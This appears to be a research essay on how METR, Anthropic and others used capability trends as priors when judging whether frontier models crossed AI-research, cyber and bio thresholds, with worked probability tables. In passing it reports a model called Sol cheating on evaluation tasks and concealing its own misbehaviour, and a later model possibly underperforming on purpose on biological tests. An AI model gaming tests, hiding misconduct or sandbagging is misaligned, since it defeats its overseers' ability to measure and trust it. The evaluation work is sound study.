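METR had no robust measurement, but it concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It inferred that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

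METR did not publish how much weight it gave the trend. To show how much difference the trend could have made, this example uses an invented threshold, a horizon of 160 hours (about a month of working time) for full automation. METR set no such figure. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February. Extrapolating from there with METR's two doubling times gives between 20 and 36 hours for a leading model in late June, so the example centres the trend prior on 27 hours. For the test result, it uses the 71-hour estimate, which leaves out the cheating runs, with a standard error of 2.5 doublings, as before.

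| Treatment of the trend | Probability that Sol exceeds 160 hours | A miss must be this many times as bad as a false alarm to justify "crossed" |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it (flat prior in doublings) | 32% | about 2 |
| Use it with a standard deviation of 2 doublings | 10% | about 9 |
| Use it with a standard deviation of 1 doubling | 0.5% | about 190 |

With the narrower prior, the trend gets 86% of the weight, and the chance that the threshold has been crossed goes from serious to remote. An evaluator who thinks a miss would be 50 times as bad as a false alarm would declare the threshold crossed with the wider prior but not with the narrower one. METR's actual interval extends much further upwards than downwards, so a normal curve probably understates the chance of a very long horizon. In this example, the trend makes the determination less cautious and could easily change the result.

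But the 71-hour figure comes from only one way of treating the data. Under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, the upper end of the interval is 40 hours, which would put Sol far below 160 hours even without the trend. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours, above the 160-hour threshold. METR therefore used the trend mainly to help decide which set of scores to believe.

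There are good reasons to think METR chose correctly. Sol's longest estimate came from counting tasks on which it had cheated as successes, and a model can find a hidden answer without being capable of a month of research. The cheating explains the huge estimate without a trend break, so the estimate is weak evidence for one. OpenAI's other benchmarks may also be better evidence than they seem. Cheating usually inflates scores, so if Sol's scores were still unremarkable, its ability without cheating was probably unremarkable too. This inference fails if the graders had already marked the cheating runs as failures, or if the benchmarks were too easy to separate the best models.

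METR's conclusion still needs a further step, because "not significantly beyond the state of the art" compares Sol with other models, whereas the threshold is an absolute level of ability. At the time, METR could say only that Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. If nobody knows how far the leading model is from a threshold, a model close to it in ability could be close to the threshold too. Experience of using the leading models fills this gap. If researchers who work with them every day still have to do much of the research themselves, a model of similar strength will not replace them either. METR had argued from real-world use in its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report. The argument is sensible and doesn't need a trend line, but it does need evidence that Sol is similar in strength to the leading models, which is the fact in doubt.

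The trend is least useful for settling that doubt, because it describes how models usually improve. It makes a break unlikely in advance but contains no information on whether Sol was the exception. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR stated a percentile, a date and a warning about trend breaks. In its judgment of Sol, it gave no forecast and no estimate of the chance of a break, so readers cannot tell how wide the prior was. The table shows how much that width can matter.

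A better test might have reduced the need to rely on the trend. METR noted that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Evaluators could fix the bugs that Sol exploited, make the rules more explicit and repeat the long tasks. Even a few runs without cheating would have been informative, because discarding the cheating attempts had left METR with no data on several of the most useful tasks.

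Much of the safety case also depended on this judgment. METR focused more on Sol's capabilities than on its alignment because it believed limited capability was the more important barrier to catastrophic loss of control for current models. Sol had shown some bad tendencies, including concealing its own misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these, but that would have offered little protection if Sol had been much more capable than it seemed.

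Later evidence supports METR's judgement. When METR examined Anthropic's research in autumn 2026, it found that AI was helping mainly as an assistant, with few signs of fully autonomous contributions. By then, Anthropic had unreleased models stronger than its public ones. It would therefore be surprising if Sol had been able to automate AI research months earlier, although METR could not have had this evidence in June, and it comes from a different company.

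### Anthropic's test for acceleration

Anthropic used its capabilities index, the AECI, to look for a change in the pace of progress. It fitted a line to the scores of its leading models over time and divided the recent slope by the earlier one. A slope ratio of 2 means the score is rising twice as fast as before.

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. Most of that range is above the doubling in its AI research threshold, but the threshold also requires automation to account for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic judged that the threshold had not been crossed, though it said it was less confident in this than in earlier determinations.

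A ratio based on one new model is bound to be unstable. Anthropic later reported that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the old trend line, which rose by 13.6 points a year. At that rate, 5.8 points is about five months of extra progress. The slope ratio would be about 1.9 if the faster period began six months before the model appeared, 2.7 if it began three months before, and 3.6 if it began two months before. This is a simplified calculation, not Anthropic's own fit, but it shows that a single high score can produce almost any ratio in the reported range, depending on where one places the break.

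The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only about 1 point above the same old trend line, within the usual error. Anthropic's slope ratio uses only models that advance the company's frontier, so it excluded Opus 4.7, which scored lower than Mythos Preview. Some people took the Opus 4.7 score as evidence that Mythos had not sped up Anthropic's research. Counting only frontier models is defensible, since a company may release a cheaper model that is weaker than its best. But it also means that when one exceptional model raises the ratio, only a later frontier model can correct it.

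Two patterns could explain a result like Mythos Preview's. In a one-off jump, perhaps from training a much larger model, scores rise once and then improve at the old rate. In a lasting acceleration, they keep rising faster than before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by thezvi, argues that scores from Anthropic's public models alone were compatible with a one-off jump, but that scores from its unreleased models were not. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.)

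METR obtained those scores in an 11-week investigation at Anthropic that ended in late October 2026, reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The index has grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before then (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data included three unreleased models that, according to The Indian Express, had finished training between July and October. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

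The reported size of the acceleration changed several times over the year:

| Occasion in 2026 | Speed relative to earlier progress |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview card, April | 1.86 to 4.3 |
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private version of that report | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 card, September | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 card | About 1.7 |
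| METR's assessment, with unreleased models, November | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |

These figures do not all measure the same thing, so the table doesn't show progress speeding up and slowing down. The range is narrower in November than in April, as expected with more models after the break. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 comes mostly from the unreleased models, so an evaluator with only the public models would have seen less acceleration than Anthropic's staff could see.

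The August figures mattered most because they were so close to 2. Anthropic said publicly that it had not reached the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. METR also thought that the public report understated the acceleration. Zinner notes, however, that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. The slope ratio was 1.97 with a wide interval, so it could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

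### When a break becomes the new baseline

After Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 5 reportedly fell on the newer, steeper line, so it was "on trend" in a different sense from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If the new line is twice as steep as the old one, a model exactly on it after a year will be 13.6 points above the old trend. Anyone who compares that model only with the new line will find nothing unusual.

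Whether to update the trend line depends on its purpose. An evaluator forecasting the ability of next month's model should give weight to the faster recent trend, because the old one will probably underestimate it. But the old line needs to stay fixed if the evaluator is looking for acceleration, which is measured as the difference between the two lines. If one regularly updated line were used for both purposes, it would absorb each acceleration as soon as the acceleration had lasted long enough to be convincing.

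Anthropic and METR avoided the simplest form of this mistake by continuing to report how fast progress was relative to an earlier period. But it is hard to keep recent acceleration out of the baseline. Anthropic fitted the line for its Opus 4.7 comparison to models up to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR later dated the start of the faster period to October 2025. If METR is right, Anthropic's line already included a few months of acceleration, and both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 were further above the pre-acceleration trend than they seemed.

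The baseline could also have been too low. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. METR added that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where models may be improving faster than elsewhere.

Anthropic's policy is meant to keep the baseline from drifting by excluding progress caused by AI. Zinner reports that the company compares its current pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. But someone has to decide which progress AI caused. If Anthropic attributes an acceleration to its human researchers, the faster pace becomes part of the baseline, and the company has to progress faster still to reach a doubling.

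METR's own estimates show how large this effect could be. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, while stressing that the number was uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, of which AI would account for 0.72. Without AI, Anthropic would still be progressing 1.18 times as fast as before, and its present pace is 1.6 times that baseline. On these assumptions, AI would be doubling the pace of progress only if Anthropic were progressing at almost 2.7 times the historical rate, which is near the top of METR's interval.

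The same data can therefore support opposite conclusions about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read the assessment and Anthropic's policy and thought the company already had. Someone who takes the counterfactual baseline literally could say it was still some way short. They would disagree about how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe.

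### Does the test only ever reassure?

An obvious objection is that using trends in these cases can only make determinations less cautious. Evaluators treat being on trend as evidence that a model is below the threshold, but when a model is above trend, they look for an innocent explanation rather than concluding that it is dangerous.

Anthropic's slope test has a good defence against part of this, which is that a screening test can be useful in only one direction. AI cannot have doubled the pace of progress if the pace has not doubled, so a ratio clearly below 2 would rule out that route to the threshold. A ratio above 2 does not establish the cause, so this use of the test is consistent as long as evaluators respond to a high ratio by withdrawing the reassurance and investigating the cause.

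The defence is weaker if the investigation depends on evidence that only the developer can see. People outside Anthropic cannot interview its researchers or compare their work with and without AI, so METR's access made a real difference. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR considered causes other than computing power. New hires, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR thought they could not explain why it had lasted. These innocent explanations became less convincing as the faster trend continued, and METR revised its view of the risk. The follow-up to a screening test should work this way, although this one took about seven months from the Mythos Preview card to METR's report.

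Even for ruling out acceleration, the test is less reliable than it sounds, because the index is out of date by the time anyone reads it. An improvement affects the trend only after researchers have used it to train a model and tested that model. A low slope ratio can therefore show that research had not accelerated some months ago, but it is weak evidence about the present. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in a stock-market filing of 26 October, which warned that the company might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred.

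The screening-test defence does not apply to METR's judgment of Sol, because METR had no low trend reading that ruled anything out. The test was unclear, and METR relied partly on earlier models to judge which interpretation was more likely. This is ordinary Bayesian reasoning, and it may well have produced the right answer. But an evaluator who uses a low forecast to discount a high score should also be willing to use a high forecast to discount a low one.

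### A threshold met by forecast

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the AI research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it declared in a filing that the threshold was met, based on future models. Anthropic's policy allows this because the acceleration condition applies when the company observes *or expects* a doubling.

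Here the trend made the determination more cautious. An evaluator who considered only the latest model would have left the threshold at "not crossed". Anthropic used the forecast to declare it crossed before the current model supplied the evidence. Declaring it early partly makes up for the index's delay. This case resembles the earlier worked case in which a high trend outweighed a low test result, though Anthropic was also forecasting models that did not yet exist.

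Outsiders cannot judge how good the forecast was. Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind or state how much acceleration it expected from them. METR had seen such forecasts, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing them or most of the evidence it had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and its position relative to the policy.

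The secrecy would be more worrying if the forecast had led to the opposite result. A company that declares a threshold crossed on private evidence takes on extra obligations, so outsiders have less reason to suspect it of choosing a convenient trend than if it had declared the threshold not crossed, when it may be avoiding those obligations. Readers can miss a lot in the second case. METR privately calculated a figure of 1.97, but the public report gave only "less than 2", which was true but didn't show how little room was left.

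## How reliable capability trends are as priors

The trends that METR and Anthropic relied on had changed a good deal over the previous two years. This matters because a prior based on a trend is only as good as the trend's past forecasts. The prior also has to add information that the new test does not provide, and trends and tests often have the same faults.

### How the trends have changed

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Nine months later, METR noted that horizons had grown about sixfold. At the original rate they would have grown about 2.4 times, so a forecast based on that rate would have been about 1.3 doublings too low.

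The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, keeps a similar record for cyber tasks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two internal estimates of the doubling time, made three months apart. The second is just over half the first.

| Date of estimate | Trend | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | METR, software and research tasks since 2019 | about 7 months |
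| November 2025 | AISI, cyber tasks | 8 months |
| January 2026 | METR, models since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| January 2026 | METR, models since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| February 2026 | AISI, cyber tasks since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| May 2026 | AISI's calculation from METR's 80% horizons since late 2024 | 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview |

Some of this change came from changes to the tests. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 to 89, though the models were mostly the same. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which steepened the trend line. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

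AISI checked its February estimate by leaving out each model in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the trend. Then Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better than either of AISI's estimates implied. In May, AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Its check had shown that the past trend was stable, but not that the next model would follow it.

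Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). At AISI's February rate, 7 months is about 1.5 doublings, so a model that evaluators expected to manage 10-hour tasks would instead manage 28-hour ones. This conversion is rough because the two organisations use different scales.

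Epoch's general index has been much steadier. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, Epoch puts progress at 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. An evaluator who extended this trend through 2025 and 2026 would have predicted the index well. But the steady period is only about two years long, and it began with a break in the trend, as Epoch AI found that several measures clearly accelerated around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. The index also averages over many kinds of work, so an evaluator making a cyber determination can't rely much on its steadiness, because cyber ability can rise sharply while the index stays on trend.

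People who forecast breaks from trend have not done reliably better. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls having thought that very fast progress in 2025 was plausible, perhaps reaching an 8-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress was about 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jump. In 2026 he erred in the other direction. thezvi reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed progress up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic either. So there is still a case for using trends despite their poor record, partly because informed judgement has a poor record too.

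### Fitting error, scatter and breaks

Statistical software normally reports only the fitting error, which is the uncertainty about a curve's slope and height if that kind of curve is the right one. A forecast can also be wrong because the evaluator chose the wrong kind of curve, because the new model lies above or below the right curve by the usual amount, or because the model departs from the curve altogether.

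As described earlier, four trend shapes fit METR's past results about equally well, but one of them levels off and would almost never reach a one-month horizon. The fitting error around any one curve therefore covers little of the uncertainty in the forecast. More data from the same period would narrow the interval around each curve, but the evaluator still wouldn't know which curve to use.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units in the way that a thermometer does. If so, whether progress is exponential, or whether a new model was a big leap, depends on the scale. Epoch instead counts how many months ahead of trend a model is. Months are equal units, but for a record-breaking score the count still depends on the shape of the trend line, because Epoch has to extend the line beyond all earlier models' scores to find when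 it would have reached the new one.

The scatter of individual models around the trend is easier to estimate. METR's January table gives new-suite horizons for five leading models released in 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of those horizons against release date has a typical error of about 0.3 doublings. This probably understates the scatter, because there are only five models and they all come from one year without a large break in the trend.

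The table below adds these errors one at a time. The threshold is two doublings above a six-month forecast, as in the earlier worked example. The straight-line fit has a standard deviation of about 0.1 doublings. For the choice of period, the table uses 0.55 doublings, half the gap between the forecasts from METR's two doubling times. The last row assumes a 10% chance of a break of 1.5 doublings, the size of Mythos Preview's.

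| Errors included | Chance that the model is above the threshold, before testing |
|---|---|
| Fitting error | practically zero |
| Fitting error and scatter | practically zero |
| Fitting error, scatter and choice of period | 0.08% |
| All of these and a 10% chance of a break | 2.2% |

If an evaluator counted only the fitting error, no realistic test could overturn their prior. Almost all of the final 2.2% comes from breaks in the trend. The worked example's prior, with a standard deviation of a full doubling, gave nearly the same probability, so it was wide enough only if breaks of this size happen about one time in ten. With the example's test result, the full prior gives a 7% probability that the model has crossed the threshold. If breaks are twice as common, the probability is 11%, which is above the 9.1% cutoff that applies when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

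Nobody knows how often models break from the trend precisely enough to say whether a trend prior is better than a flat one. In the earlier comparison, the trend prior did worse once about 8% of models broke away far enough to cross the threshold. METR rescored 14 models in January. If one model in a record of that length had been a break, the best estimate of the frequency would be 7%, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 34%. A record of 14 models is therefore too short to establish whether the true frequency is above or below 8%, and so is one several times as long.

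Breaks may also come in clusters, in which case their average frequency is misleading. Reasoning models lifted several measures at once in 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 broke AISI's trends in the spring of 2026. If a new technique or a larger scale of training causes a break at one company, its rivals may soon have it too. Evaluators should widen their priors for every developer after the first break, even if they can't yet tell whether the break will last.

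A smaller problem is that a model's position relative to the trend can depend on when it is tested. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. Epoch found that the early version was close to GPT-5.5 and the April version was much stronger. The model moved from modestly above trend to far above it during development, so a determination based on an early version can be out of date before release.

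### How METR's trend depends on its analysis

METR had mistakenly been using a statistical penalty that made its fitted curves too shallow. This lowered the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of recent ones by up to 20%, so the trend looked steeper than it should have. METR corrected the mistake and, in an analysis published in March 2026, examined how much other reasonable modelling choices would matter.

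One analysis replaced the logistic curve with about ten alternatives, including curves that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks and methods that assume no particular formula. For recent models, the alternatives cut the 50% horizon by up to 35%. One of the simplest, which gives every model's curve the same steepness, best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Treating every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task cut recent estimates by 10 to 15%.

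Errors in the human times could matter more. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. When METR corrected for these errors and left out the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by more than half, from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes. METR warned against relying on the corrected figures because they depend on guessing what the results would look like without noise.

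Most of the corrections lower the newest models' horizons and hardly change the older models', so they would make the recent trend less steep. METR has acknowledged that people have timed few of the long tasks, and that a consistent error in the estimated lengths of these tasks would distort the 2025 acceleration. Part of the apparent speed-up may therefore come from the measurements. An evaluator who extrapolates from the 89-day doubling time could forecast too high and make a more cautious determination than the evidence justifies.

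The choice of tasks remains METR's largest source of uncertainty. Opus 4.6's sharp drop without the public tasks, mentioned earlier, came almost entirely from a few research-engineering tasks on which it did far better than the previous Opus model, succeeding 100% of the time rather than 0% on one and 100% rather than 25% on another. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine. Even so, a few tasks that happen to suit one model can change its position on the trend.

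ErnestScribbler (2026), an outside analyst, retested the human times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* by including people's failed attempts and the uncertainty in the task lengths. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, whereas most of METR's corrections lowered them. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, a pattern that might also affect the doubling time.

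With a four-month doubling time, a 10% error in the doubling time changes a six-month forecast by less than 0.2 doublings, while a 2.3-fold difference in the horizon changes it by 1.2 doublings. The trend is therefore a better guide to how much stronger the next model will be than to whether it will exceed a fixed threshold in hours.

Evidence from real work gives a similar result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. A logistic curve of the kind METR uses, fitted to these two groups of tasks, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, which is close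 to METR's recent rate. But the October horizon is less than a seventh of the 16 hours or more that METR estimated for Mythos Preview in the spring.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws a harsher conclusion from OpenAI's data, arguing that the length of real tasks completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart would imply. The two findings are compatible because the success rate on long tasks improved more than the horizon at high reliability did. The same rough curves put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. These 80% figures are uncertain because they extend the curves well below two hours, and OpenAI cautioned that staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. But a prior for a threshold that requires reliable work needs to be based on the trend at high reliability,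 which may be much slower than the trend at 50% success.

### When the trend and the test share errors

The formula for combining a trend with a test assumes that their errors are independent. Evaluators usually derive both from the same tasks and the same estimates of how long those tasks take humans, and they run the models with similar software. If the long tasks take humans less time than METR estimates, the error raises the scores of earlier models, the forecast based on them, and the new model's score. The trend and the test will then agree partly because they share that error.

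Suppose the correlation between the two errors is ρ. Using the earlier symbols, s for the trend's standard deviation and σ for the test's, the best combined estimate gives the trend a weight of

w = (σ² − ρsσ) / (s² + σ² − 2ρsσ)

and has a variance of

V = s²σ²(1 − ρ²) / (s² + σ² − 2ρsσ)

If ρ is zero, these formulas reduce to the earlier ones. The table below uses the worked example's values, s = 1 and σ = 1.5, with ρ = 0.5. A shared error of about 0.87 doublings, or a factor of 1.8, would produce that correlation. ErnestScribbler's analysis suggests that shared errors could be larger.

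| Trend forecast | Test result | Probability crossed, errors treated as independent | Probability crossed, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | −1.2 | 7.5% | 11.1% |
| −2 | +0.5 | 7.0% | 4.7% |

In the first case, the trend and the test both put the model at about 17 hours, against a threshold of 40. An evaluator who treats them as separate evidence will be too confident, and at ten to one, using the correct probability reverses the determination. Evaluators run this risk whenever they are reassured by an "on trend" result.

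In the second case, allowing for the shared error makes the evaluator less worried. An error shared by the trend and the test can't explain why they differ by 2.5 doublings, so the difference must come from an error in only one of them, and in this example the test has more error of its own. Shared errors therefore don't always favour a less cautious determination. They make agreement less reassuring, but they may also justify giving an alarming disagreement even less weight than the simple formula does.

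METR's trend may look neat partly because its measurements share errors. For the five 2025 models, METR's confidence intervals imply typical errors of about 0.45 doublings. If those errors were independent, the models should scatter at least that far from the trend line, but they scatter by only about 0.3 doublings. Five models are too few to settle this, but METR has separately noted that models' results are correlated, which makes comparisons between models more precise than the individual horizon estimates. It also cautioned that its old and new task suites overlap heavily, so the similarity of their trends is a weaker check than it seems.

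Some errors shared by a trend and a new test have a known direction. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task to compare new results with old ones. In its simulated network attacks, it allows up to 100 million, and it finds that recent models gain most from a larger allowance. The low limit therefore probably makes both the latest scores too low and the trend too flat. An attacker with a large budget would not have this limit, so combining the trend with the test would make a determination less cautious than it should be.

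AISI has good reason to keep the limit, because without it the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. Saturation also makes a break in the trend hard to see. Epoch found that saturation had hidden the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview until harder benchmarks became available. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the problem is getting worse.

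Evaluators can reduce the overlap between the trend and the test by basing them on different sets of tasks, preferably written by different people. Epoch's cyber index partly does this because its benchmarks come from many organisations. Records of real use are even more independent, but they have their own errors.

### Thresholds defined as a speed-up

Using a trend as a prior is circular if the threshold is a faster rate of progress, as in Anthropic's doubling condition. Anyone who extends the old trend assumes that progress hasn't sped up, and therefore that the model hasn't helped to cross the threshold.

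METR's estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 times the earlier pace with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, can show how strong this effect is. With a flat prior on a logarithmic scale, there is a 37% chance that the true figure is above 2. Now suppose an evaluator starts from the old trend and expects the pace to stay within about 20% of its earlier value, as one standard deviation. The combined estimate falls to 1.5, and the chance of a doubling falls to less than 1%. The evaluator has discounted a measured acceleration because there was no acceleration before. (These figures concern only the pace, not whether AI caused the change.)

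Past trends are some evidence about future progress. The pace of progress doesn't double in most years, so someone who expected it to double every year would usually be wrong. But this steady record comes from a time when people did nearly all the research. It is much better evidence of how steadily human researchers make progress than of what will happen once AI does a large share of the work.

Another approach is to forecast the pace of progress from its causes instead of from past trends. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that software improvements are only one source of better models, so they would have to come perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If that matters as much as labour, labour has to speed up by roughly the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to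 9 times. Because new ideas get harder to find, sustaining the faster pace might now take a labour speed-up of about 10 times, which is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for themselves.

That agreement is weaker than it looks. Infobae reports that METR considered the staff estimates very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Cotra acknowledges that her reasoning also relies on several rough assumptions, and its result could be much too high or much too low. But it allows for the possibility that the pace has changed, which a forecast from the old trend doesn't.

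Extending the new, faster trend has the opposite fault, because it assumes the speed-up will last. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. To judge whether the pace has doubled, an evaluator should therefore estimate the pace from recent results and evidence about its causes, rather than use either trend as the prior.

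### Where a usable trend exists

The best capability trends are for software, because graders can check the results automatically and researchers can compare them with human working time. Epoch AI cautions that these features also make software tasks easy to train on, so models may not have improved as fast at work that is harder to check. For example, a software trend is weak evidence of progress in research judgement, which research automation also requires.

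Cyber ability also has a trend, but only for part of what the thresholds describe. Epoch's index mostly covers exploit development, in which the model attacks a known flaw. OpenAI's Critical threshold also involves finding the flaw, and Epoch found no unsaturated public benchmark for that. It instead looked at the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations, which was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Mythos Preview became available to selected companies. Those companies were also spending much more on searching for flaws, so earlier models might have found many of the same ones. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

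There is hardly any trend data on how much models help with biological weapons. What matters is how much more a person can do with the model than without it, and measuring this properly takes trials with people, often in a laboratory. Developers can't repeat those trials for every model, so there is no long series of comparable results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI's first trends report measures cyber progress by the length of tasks, but for biology it gives findings such as models cutting a step in genetic engineering from weeks to days and some barriers for non-specialists "eroding". Those findings are worrying, but they can't be extrapolated to predict next year's level of risk.

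The written tests that developers do repeat aren't a good substitute. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's November 2026 system card, notes that scores fell slightly on the tests for the lower biological threshold, High, and rose slightly on those for Critical. The model's abilities might have changed that little, or it might have deliberately underperformed, since it showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. An evaluator could use the general capabilities index in place of a biological trend, but would have to guess how many index points correspond to a given amount of practical help. Allowing properly for the uncertainty in that guess makes the prior so wide that the determination has to rest on the biological evidence, even though that evidence is weak.

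## The precautionary argument for flat or pessimistic priors

There is so little trend data on biological weapons that any reasonable prior has to be very wide. The precautionary argument goes further, and would have evaluators use a flat or pessimistic prior even for software and cyber attack, where they do have a trend. It has three premises:

1. A miss may be catastrophic and irreversible, whereas a developer can undo a false alarm.
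2. A trend misleads most when a model has jumped ahead of it, which is also when misses happen.
3. When people disagree about the prior, one that presumes safety should not decide the matter.

The argument borrows from environmental and health regulation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Regulators had often waited for proof until the damage was severe, as they did with asbestos and lung disease. But the Rio wording is about how to act under uncertainty, so an argument for a pessimistic prior also needs a claim about what to believe.

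### Irreversible harm

Economists have a reason to treat irreversible harm differently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that reversible options have extra value when a decision-maker is uncertain about the outcomes and may learn more later. For example, someone who clears a rainforest this year can't decide next year to keep it.

The same reasoning applies to a determination. Suppose a better test will settle the question in a month. A false alarm then lasts only a month, and its harm might be 0.2 instead of 1. If the harm from a miss is still 10, the action cutoff falls from 9.1% to 0.2/10.2, or 2%. The model in the earlier worked example had a 7% chance of having crossed the threshold with the trend counted in full, so the developer should treat it as over the threshold until the better test is ready. This depends on the miss being irreversible.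 If limiting a miss to a month also cut its harm to a fifth, from 10 to 2, the cutoff would return to 9.1%.

Some misses are easier to reverse than others. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add filters or withdraw access, but it can't recall the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) once it has published them, or take back a weapon design that a user has obtained. Some false alarms do lasting harm too. If attackers exploit a flaw that a withheld model would have found first, releasing the model later doesn't help the victims.

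So the premise is true of some decisions and not others. Where it is true, it is a good reason to set a low cutoff for action, but it doesn't make the model any more likely to have crossed the threshold.

### Misses and jumps

When the trend is well below the threshold, only a model that has jumped above the trend can be over the threshold, so every miss involves a jump. In the earlier comparison, 5 of the 100 models have jumped, and the trend prior misses 3 of those 5. But the other 95 are where the trend predicted. Knowing that every miss comes from a jump doesn't tell an evaluator how likely the next model is to have jumped.

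A trend-based prior can account for sudden jumps by including trend breaks. In the worked example, a prior with a 10% chance of a break the size of Claude Mythos Preview's, about 1.5 doublings, gave the model a 7% chance of having crossed the threshold. Being certain of a break that size would raise the probability to only 28%, because the model's expected position would still be half a doubling short of the threshold. The flat prior gives 63%, which the trend-based prior would match only if the evaluator were certain of a break of about 2.1 doublings. The risk of a jump therefore justifies a wider prior, but justifying a flat one would require a much stronger claim about jumps.

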